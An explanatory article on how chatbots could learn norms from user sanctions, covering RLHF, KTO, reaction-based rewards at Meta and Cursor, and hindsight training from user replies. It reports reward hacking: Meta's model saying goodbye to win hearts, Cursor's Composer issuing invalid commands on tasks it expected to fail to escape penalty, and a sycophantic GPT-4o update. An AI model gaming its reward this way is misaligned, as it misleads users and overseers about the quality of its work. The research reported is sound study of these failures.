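# Sanctioning a Deployed Chatbot Directly or Sanctioning Users in Its Presence: How Each Feedback Channel Could Shape Its Behaviour

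## What it means to sanction a chatbot, directly or through other users

Most chatbots learn how to behave before release, when the company that builds them pays people to compare their replies and trains them on those judgements. A chatbot that keeps learning after release can also learn from its users' approval and disapproval. Users can praise or rebuke the chatbot for what it has just written. They can also praise or rebuke each other in a conversation it has access to, and it could learn from that much as a new employee learns the habits of an office from hearing the boss tell off a colleague.

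Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use "sanction" to mean any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, which is broader than the everyday sense of a penalty. Thank-yous, frowns, downvotes and bans are all sanctions in this sense. The direct channel consists of sanctions that users aim at the bot for its own behaviour, and the observed channel consists of sanctions that users aim at one another where the bot can see them.

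Suppose a woodworking forum runs a bot that answers questions and joins discussions. A beginner posts a photograph of a first dovetail joint, full of gaps, and asks what went wrong. In one version, the bot replies that the joint would make good kindling, and two members tell it that nobody here talks to newcomers like that. In the other, a long-standing member posts the same reply, and the same two members give him the same rebuke while the bot is in the thread. Only the offender differs, and much of the difficulty of the observed channel comes from that difference.

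### Norms, and why onlookers learn from a rebuke

Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages its opposite, across a large group of people who mostly do not know each other. The pattern is conventional if people continue it because of precedent. One forum member scolding a joker does not create a norm, but a forum has a norm against mocking beginners if members reliably scold anyone who does it and later arrivals take up the scolding.

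Appropriateness is the broader notion of how well behaviour fits a particular role, setting and community. The regulars on the woodworking forum may jeer at each other's joints, but jeering at a beginner's would be out of place. Behaviour can be appropriate without being good. Leibo and colleagues point out that whole societies treated slavery as appropriate, so a bot that learned its community's norms perfectly could still learn bad ones.

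A sanction can have an effect even if its target never learns of it. If someone tells a friend that the president behaved appallingly, the president will never hear of it, but the friend learns more about what their circle expects of a president. From examples like this, Leibo and colleagues conclude that a key function of sanctioning is to signal to everybody else what is normative. They also give a formal version, in which an actor is sensitive to a sanction if remembering it makes the sanctioned act less likely. Their later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), contrasts sanctions with rewards in reinforcement learning, where a reward is a number that one agent receives and tries to increase. On their account, a sanction is information that anyone who comes across it can use.

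People can learn from a punishment that an act is wrong, but what they learn depends partly on what they believe about the punisher. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) asked 358 participants to read about invented societies in which an authority catches somebody "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of the culprit's "jats". Participants didn't know what daxing was, so they had little besides the punishment to judge it by. They judged punished acts to be more wrong than unpunished ones. Harsher punishment strengthened this judgement when they believed that the authority cared about justice, but the effect was much weaker when the story described an authority with no particular concern for justice. Participants revised their opinions of the act and the punisher at the same time.

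Who does the punishing also matters. In the money-sharing games of *The source of punishment matters*, observers formed stronger beliefs about what others give and approve of when an uninvolved third party punished a stingy player than when the injured party did, and they then shared more themselves. The forum members who defend the beginner are third parties, so a complaint from the beginner would presumably influence an onlooker less than theirs, although results from a laboratory game about money may not carry over to a forum thread about dovetails.

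Evidence from real forums is more mixed. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied two large Reddit communities where moderators often explain publicly why they have removed a post. Users who commented in a thread containing such an explanation later posted more than matched users who had not, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve. The study used commenting in the thread as a proxy for reading the explanation, so some of these bystanders may have missed it. An earlier study of the streaming site Twitch, which Jhaver and colleagues cite, found a clearer effect. After a ban for some type of behaviour, other people's messages contained less of it.

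### A bot that its community trains

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose putting a chatbot in the position of such a newcomer. A company would supply a general base model with basic legal and safety protections. Communities and app developers would each take a copy, which would develop separately as it learned continually from its own users. Members of a community's forum could correct the bot when it misbehaved, or correct one another while "in view" of it. The paper sketches this design but does not test it. It also describes the bot as a public good, which members may be tempted to leave others to train.

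The first reason given for having a chatbot learn from sanctions, rather than from one careful set of rules for everybody, is that norms are local. A comedy-writing assistant may swear and a kindergarten teacher's assistant may not, and a model that tries to satisfy both audiences ends up sounding bland and corporate. A developer also can't work out the local standard from general principles, because much of it is arbitrary. The community could have settled on a different standard, so the only way to find out which one it has is to look at how its members treat each other.

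Much of the standard is also unwritten. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can state it as a rule in shared language, and implicit if they recognise violations but can't agree on the wording. Their standard example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. The two kinds can conflict, as on a road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour where everyone expects drivers to do 75. The woodworking forum's written rules might forbid insults without defining when teasing becomes one. Anyone who tried to write that rule would have to decide how long someone remains a beginner, and whether teasing a beginner who joked first counts as an insult.

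Norms also change, sometimes quickly. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues (2018) in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about a quarter of the group. A model trained once, on last year's verdicts from hired raters, cannot follow such a switch. Hired raters may also be less accurate judges than current users. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a post's toxicity more accurately when they share a social identity with its writer.

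This shows only that a rulebook would leave things out, not that learning from sanctions would work. Leibo and colleagues want to keep explicit rules for broad prohibitions, such as a ban on obscenity in a given app, and leave the finer distinctions to learning.

The software must also recognise sanctions. The simplest device that Leibo and colleagues consider is a "sanction now" button, with one version to encourage and another to discourage. They reject it as the main tool because it would miss nuance and be inflexible. One press after the kindling joke would not show whether the member minded the sarcasm, the choice of target or the missing advice about the joint. Some communities also ignore the official buttons and sanction in words. So they prefer software that detects approval and disapproval in ordinary language, combined with hints from behaviour, such as a user breaking off or restarting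 the conversation. They also suggest giving the bot records of past moderation, since what got people banned before is evidence about the norm.

This preference depends on members of a culture agreeing on what counts as a rebuke, even where they disagree about what deserves one. If they do, a model trained on a lot of ordinary text could recognise disapproval on a forum whose norms it does not yet know. Leibo and colleagues think this agreement is high within a culture, but they show how it can fail across cultures with the example of an anthropologist who kept missing her Inuit hosts' warnings about displays of emotion, so that they had to give stronger and stronger ones. Online subcultures can cause the same trouble on a small scale. The paper mentions that toxicity filters score some posts by drag queens as hostile because the posts express affection through insults. Among woodworkers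 who greet good work with abuse, a crude detector would learn the norm backwards, whereas a button at least makes clear whether the verdict is good or bad.

Chatbots have already taken part in threads with several people. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes a version that followed a conversation among several users and decided when to answer and when to stay quiet. The company treated the feature as a pilot and, according to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, began to wind it down on July 9, 2026. A bot in a shared thread can observe what happens there, but it needs a further mechanism to learn from it.

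### From a rebuke to a change in behaviour

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text and drawing from those probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, that gives the probability of every possible reply $y$ in a context $x$. For the forum's bot to learn its lesson, the kindling joke must become less probable when $x$ is a beginner's question.

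The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) sets out in two phases. In the first phase people compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred reply the higher score $r$. The gap between the scores serves as a prediction of the human verdict:

$$P(y^{w} \text{ preferred to } y^{l}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^{w}) - r(x, y^{l})\big)$$

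The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance that people will choose the first reply is 50 per cent when the gap is zero and about 88 per cent when it is 2. On the forum, the kindling joke could be the losing reply $y^{l}$, and a patient explanation of how to mark out a dovetail could be the winning reply $y^{w}$.

In the second phase, training adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

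$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own replies. The second term, scaled by $\beta$, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise the score may exploit the reward model's errors. For instance, the woodworking bot might learn that praising every joint excessively scores well, and stop mentioning the gaps.

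Developers often repeat the two phases, and *Equilibrate RLHF* notes that each round uses the model it starts from as the reference. For a bot that never stops learning, the penalty therefore limits how far it can move in one round, but not how far it can drift over a year of rounds.

RLHF changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its response to any input. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and add feedback to the context, the text the model reads before it replies. The context includes the thread so far, the operator's standing instructions and any notes that software fetches from a memory store. After the kindling joke, a memory system could save a note that members object to jokes at a beginner's expense, and add it to the context when the next beginner posts. Such a note takes effect immediately, and a moderator can read, correct or delete it.

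Leibo and colleagues assign explicit norms to a model's context and implicit norms to its weights, which they say are expensive and slow to change. But they also observe in their 2026 paper that language models can extend the pattern in a handful of examples to a new case, so a few saved rebukes in the context might convey a norm that nobody has put into words. *SCENE* (2026), a test that places a model in a group chat where scripted participants sanction a breach, gives the model the conversation but no statement of the norm. Still, Leibo and colleagues regard changing the weights as a much more robust way to get a behaviour than putting an instruction in the prompt.

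Keeping feedback in context adds to the computation needed for each reply. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) works out what happens when a memory only grows and the model reads all of it every time. Suppose each rebuke leaves a note of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the bot writes one reply per rebuke. After 1,000 rebukes, it reads 100,000 tokens of notes before each reply and has read about 50 million in total. Twice as many rebukes would double the number of tokens read before each reply and roughly quadruple the total. A system can instead fetch only the notes that look relevant, but it may miss the one that matters. Models can also underuse evidence from far back in a long context, as *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) points out.

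A chatbot doesn't have to reread what it has learned in its weights, but a new update can damage what earlier updates stored, a problem known as catastrophic interference. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studies a very simple case of this problem. The experimenters taught Qwen3 models twenty facts one after another, each time updating the weights already changed by the previous facts, and checked whether the models could still use the earlier ones. Varied training examples helped the models apply a new fact to unseen questions more than strict repetition did. If norms behave like facts in this respect, which is far from certain, a bot would learn more from ten members objecting in different ways than from one objection repeated ten times.

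### Whose behaviour the sanction judges

When the members rebuke the bot, the training system has all the data RLHF needs: a context, a reply that the policy itself produced, and a judgement of that reply. It can therefore make the reply less likely in that context. The system may still misidentify what the members objected to, but they were clearly judging the bot's behaviour.

When the members rebuke the long-standing member, they are judging a sentence the bot did not write, so the bot has no reply of its own to correct. The rebuke can still serve as an example for the reward model or as a note in the context, but this assumes that what is wrong for this member would also be wrong for the bot. That assumption is safe for the kindling joke but fails in other cases, because what is appropriate depends on role. Members might scold an ordinary user for closing somebody else's thread but be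 glad when the bot closes a duplicate. They might let an old friend tease a beginner he is teaching in person but resent the same teasing from software.

The observed channel has a compensating advantage, which is that it can teach the bot about mistakes it has not made. Users can sanction the bot directly only for things it has done, so a bot that has never mocked anyone cannot learn from direct rebukes that the forum objects to mockery. It can learn this by seeing a member rebuked for it. But members will not have rebuked each other for a fault that only the bot has, such as answering every post in a thread within two seconds, so somebody will have to tell the bot directly.

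## Ratings and reaction buttons as a reward signal

The simplest way to give the bot direct feedback is to press a button. Suppose the woodworking forum puts a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each of the bot's posts, and a member presses the thumbs-down under the kindling joke. That press is explicit feedback, or a deliberate rating. It changes the bot only if software logs it with the reply and everything the bot had read before replying, and developers then turn many such records into a reward and train the model with it.

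*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used reactions as a reward signal for its Meta AI chatbot. Users could hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with users returning. A rise of ten percentage points in hearts' share of a new user's first-day feedback was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for the same rise in thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both press hearts and return.

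About one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers assembled a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. On later conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85 per cent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the heart rate among real users. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to win hearts, and a score tends to become less trustworthy once a model is trained to raise it.

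Training a reward model on reactions takes a lot of traffic. At one heart per thousand messages, it would take roughly 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 hearts in the training set. At that rate, a forum bot that wrote 100 replies a day would get one heart every ten days. The communities that Leibo and colleagues have in mind may use reaction buttons more readily than Meta's users do, but most would still have to use a reward model trained on a larger platform, which would reflect the standards of the people whose clicks trained it.

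### How far a reward moves the bot

The reward model's score $r$ now goes into the objective from the previous section. The solution is easier to find with the KL divergence written out as the average, over the new policy's own replies, of the logarithm of new probability over old:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

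At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise $J$. That is true only if $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ has the same value for every reply, and rearranging gives the solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as updating a belief on evidence, with the old policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

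Suppose the forum's bot has only two possible replies to the beginner. With probability 0.7 it tells him to cut more carefully, and with probability 0.3 it explains how to mark out the joint. The rewards are 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first reply's weight becomes $0.7 \times e^{0.4} \approx 1.04$ and the second's becomes $0.3 \times e^{1.6} \approx 1.49$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.41 and 0.59, so the explanation is now the more likely reply.

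The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 2, the explanation's probability would rise only to 0.37, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would rise to 0.99. If the developers take the new policy as the reference and train again on the same rewards, the probability goes from 0.59 to 0.83, and to 0.94 after a third round. The effect also depends on the starting probability. Had the explanation started at one chance in a thousand, the first round would have raised it to about three in a thousand. Clicks are therefore much better at changing how often a bot uses its existing behaviours than at giving it new ones. Real training only approximates the formula, because nobody can list every possible reply.

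### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The other two rewards, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), came from models trained on expert annotators' judgements. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, such as prompts from ordinary use for the heart model and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers for the safety model. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote four candidate replies and learned from the one with the best score, under a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

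| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise is solid, though it is only from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages. The smaller rise is less certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent, and the true margin is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may have sent many of them.

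The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. People often press a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The trained models learned to say goodbye even when the conversation was not ending. One answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been, and the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

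Han and colleagues judged that the version with a weight of 0.1 struck the better balance. They suggest that future training should reward hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, since a helpfulness model should score "bye" highly only when the user is leaving. They added the rewards together, which lets a large gain on one make up for a loss on another. The same problem can arise when a new reward dilutes an old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thumbs data was one of the additions to a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic.

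### Training on single verdicts without a reward model

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, but a member who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has normally seen only one. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs.

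Developers can also skip the reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose a way to train the policy directly on unpaired yes-or-no labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO first measures how much more probable a reply has become since training began:

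$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It then compares this number with a reference point $z_0$, and training tries to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the user approved} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big] & \text{if the user disapproved} \end{cases}$$

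An approved reply has to rise above the reference point, $z_0$, and a disapproved one has to fall below it. This point is defined as the KL divergence between the new policy and the old. KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt with a reply to a different prompt and checking whether that mismatched reply has also become more probable. Suppose a member approves a reply that opens with "Lovely work!" and the bot starts to open every reply that way. The mismatched replies also become more probable, so $z_0$ rises and the loss barely falls. To lower the loss much further, the bot has to learn what made the approved reply suit its prompt.

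The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between approvals and disapprovals. If there is one approval for every ten disapprovals, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each approval ten to fifteen times. With such weights, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model did better than one trained by DPO, a popular method that needs paired replies, even after the experimenters discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. Across models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. But most of the labels came from splitting annotators' comparisons into separate good and bad examples, so the results are little evidence of how well KTO works with the careless clicks of real users.

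KTO has some protection against mistaken labels because it hardly reacts when a label strongly contradicts what the policy has learned. This keeps an accidental tap from doing much harm, but KTO would react just as weakly to a correct label that marks a real exception. For example, a bot that had firmly learned not to tease could be slow to learn that old friends on this forum enjoy teasing each other.

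### Systems that retrain on live reactions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, use a version of KTO to train the model that suggests questions when somebody opens Xiaobu, the phone assistant of the Chinese manufacturer OPPO. Xiaobu has over 150 million monthly users. The model learns from clicks on its suggestions and is updated daily on a moving window of recent data, so old clicks drop out. The click rate was 0.95 per cent with ordinary KTO and 1.61 per cent with the full system. In a separate test, daily updating alone improved the rate by about a fifth. The system also gives less weight to clicks from very active groups of users, who would otherwise dominate the training. With this weighting, the click rate rose by 9 per cent among users who had seldom clicked and hardly changed among the rest.

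The code editor Cursor updates faster still. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

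$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best to suggest something only when $p$ is above a quarter. Training raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward and lowers that of actions that earned a low one, with no reward model in between. The mathematics requires the data to come from the version that is being trained, which is why Cursor releases a new version and gathers fresh data every hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Multiplied together, these figures mean that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

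Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

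Meta gave user reactions a smaller part in training the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and kept comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. They ended up using only the predictions of thumbs-up and of continuing, and only to help choose sample replies for the model to imitate. Cursor may be able to rely more heavily on its users' reactions because accepting a line of code has consequences for the programmer that putting a heart on a chat message doesn't have for the user.

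Nie and colleagues also show why a test on live traffic has to come last. Their reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high win rate, but the depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning that the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. Their reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 did little better than chance on conversations that annotators held with the characters in later months. A bot that keeps learning therefore needs a reward model that is also kept up to date.

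### What a click leaves out

Suppose the forum's bot correctly explains the gaps in a joint, recommends the wrong angle for the next one and ends with a joke, and a member presses the thumbs-down. Training on that rating makes the whole reply less likely, including the correct explanation. With enough ratings, a reward model can learn that replies with jokes are rated lower than similar replies without them, but a small forum may never produce enough. In a long conversation, the rating may instead reflect an earlier reply or the user's own prompts, as Han and colleagues note.

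A click also doesn't show what the bot should have written. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), who work on code completion at Tencent, therefore train on the code that programmers keep after correcting a suggestion. They report that acceptance rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model retry a finished task when it is idle and score its own attempts, using the user's one verdict as a guide. This improved performance in their tests, though the verdicts came from simulated users. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use purchases to determine the outcome and what customers say next to identify the reasons for it.

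For a bot that is supposed to learn norms, the standard the user judged by matters even more. A thumbs-down on the forum can mean that the advice is wrong, that people don't talk like that here, or that the member is tired of bots. Only the second is a sanction for breaking a norm. Meta's hearts mixed standards in the same way. Users gave them to encouraging messages, farewells and answers that seemed correct, and the resulting reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom give hearts to refusals.

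Then there is the user who presses nothing. In one coding assistant, programmers rated only about 0.6 per cent of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Meta labelled every reply without a heart as 0, so its reward model learned two things at once:

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{approves}) \times P(\text{presses} \mid \text{approves})$$

Ninety per cent of readers might approve of some advice about glue, but only one in a thousand of those who approve might press the heart button. Sixty per cent might approve of a warm goodbye, and one in two hundred of those might press it. The goodbye would then get more than three times as many hearts per reader as the advice, although a smaller share of readers liked it.

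Shi and colleagues at OPPO are more careful about interpreting missing clicks. A user may skip a good suggestion because it sits low on the screen or next to a better one, so they label the whole set a success if the user clicked anything in it, rather than counting each unclicked suggestion as a failure. Some feedback is also missing because of how the tools are designed. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study of feedback tools at eBay, reports that some tools gave users no clear sign that a rating had gone through, or did not explain whether clicking the thumb again withdrew it.

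Developers must decide how to score a response that gets no feedback, and a model can learn to exploit whatever score they choose. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written, and the share of replies with edits began to drop. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward for edits.

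## Learning from what users say back to the bot

A member who dislikes the kindling joke may write a reply instead of clicking thumbs-down: "He asked about the gaps. Tell him to saw on the waste side of the line, and leave out the jokes about his joint." The reply identifies two faults and gives a remedy, which a click cannot do. But software has to turn the text into numbers before it can be used to change the model's weights.

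Developers can train a chatbot on users' replies in two main ways. They can classify each reply as approval or disapproval and train on that label, much as they would on a click, or they can treat the words as information about what the bot should have written. A label is easy to train on but leaves out most of what the user wrote. The second method keeps that content but depends on the model interpreting it correctly.

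### Turning a reply into a label

The crudest classifier is a list of keywords. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, compute a reward for the bot's last reply from the user's next message. Words like "incorrect" and "redo" lower the reward, and words like "thanks" and "continue" raise it. They use the reward only to decide which saved notes about a user to put in the context, so a misreading does less harm than it would if the reward were used to update the model's weights.

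To build training data, researchers usually have a language model classify the messages. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in exchange for free access. GPT-4 checked each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 13 per cent of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn contained at least one sign. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though agreement on dissatisfaction was only moderate.

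For each reply that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a better reply to match. Training on the resulting 20,000 or so pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares replies. But Phi 3 reached 32.5 per cent when the researchers trained it on 20,000 ordinary prompts, after GPT-4 had written two replies to each and picked the better one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from GPT-4's help rather than the users' complaints.

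Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used WildChat to train a reward model instead. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 per cent expressed no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. The researchers sorted messages into five levels of satisfaction and discarded the unclear middle one, which left 186,000 replies with a label $y$ from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model estimates the chance that a reply's label is above each level, and adds these up:

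$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

The kindling joke would score 1.6 if its three chances were 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and a patient explanation with chances of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.15 would score 2.8. The model can learn from single replies, so nobody has to write a better one for comparison.

The larger version of this reward model chose correctly 69.7 per cent of the time on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8 per cent, although most of the eight did better on another standard test. Peng and colleagues also found that labels from more users produced a better reward model for the same amount of data. A forum with a few dozen active members doesn't have that variety of users.

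A few wrong labels can badly skew a reward model. Users often complain when a chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found 572 such cases, about 0.3 per cent of the data, and corrected their labels. Without the correction, the smaller version of their reward model preferred a refusal in only 28.5 per cent of the test cases that called for one, compared with 90.4 per cent with it. Its accuracy on harmless requests was higher without the correction, at 97 per cent rather than 72, which suggests that it learned to favour answering almost anything.

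Praise can mislead in the same direction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found users praising chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. They also trained two models on good and bad labels alone, using KTO, the method for unpaired verdicts from the previous section, and tested them on WildBench, a set of demanding requests from real users. One model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with labels from one collection of conversations, while the other's rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with labels from a different collection.

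Researchers disagree about how common feedback is. Liu and colleagues found it in the second message of 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations they annotated by hand, whereas Peng and colleagues found it in fewer than a fifth of follow-ups from the same collection. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, which could also lead the same message to train the bot in opposite directions. Suppose the beginner answers the bot's explanation with "And what about the glue?" Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive because it shows engagement.

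### Using the reply as hindsight

Chatbots can often correct themselves after a user points out a mistake, but the correction lasts only as long as the message stays in the context. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to change the model's weights. The method compares what the model wrote with how it would have rated those words had it seen the user's response first.

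Call the conversation so far $x$, the bot's reply $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The bot writes $y$ after reading $x$, and the software records the probability that it gave each token. Once the user has responded, the software builds a second prompt that contains $x$ and also $o$, with a note that this is a future user message and that the model should use it as a guide. The same model then computes the probability of each token of the old reply under the new prompt. It writes nothing new. The difference between the two logarithms is the token's advantage:

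$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose the word "kindling" is a single token that had a probability of 0.30 when the bot wrote it. With the member's rebuke in the prompt, its probability falls to 0.02, so its advantage is $\log(0.02/0.30)$, or about −2.7. In the sentence of advice that follows, the word "saw" might go from 0.40 to 0.44, an advantage of about +0.1. Training makes tokens with a negative advantage less likely and tokens with a positive advantage more likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The bot therefore becomes much less likely to write "kindling" in such a context but continues to give the advice, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted equally against both words.

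Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a sentence. When the user objects that they had asked for only one word, the penalty falls on the added words.

The update can also be described as self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and here the teacher is the same model with the user's message in its prompt. Each update reduces the KL divergence between the model's ordinary predictions and the teacher's, which stay fixed during that update. The model gradually learns to write as if it had seen the message, even when it hasn't. This requires no reward model or second reply, only one more pass over existing text.

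*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the update has to target the first reply. The researchers gave a model written criticism of its answer, let it try again and rewarded both attempts. This improved its second answers but barely improved its first. A forum bot trained this way might get better at apologising for the kindling joke but keep making it. Training the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt did improve its first answers. The criticism came from an automated judge and concerned puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, so the study did not test feedback from vague or mistaken users.

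### What hindsight training achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for WildFeedback. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations ended after the first reply, so they had no follow-up to learn from. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a context, a reply and the user's next message. Older OpenAI models had generated the replies, so the four models were trained on users' reactions to other models' output.

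| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding prompts (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
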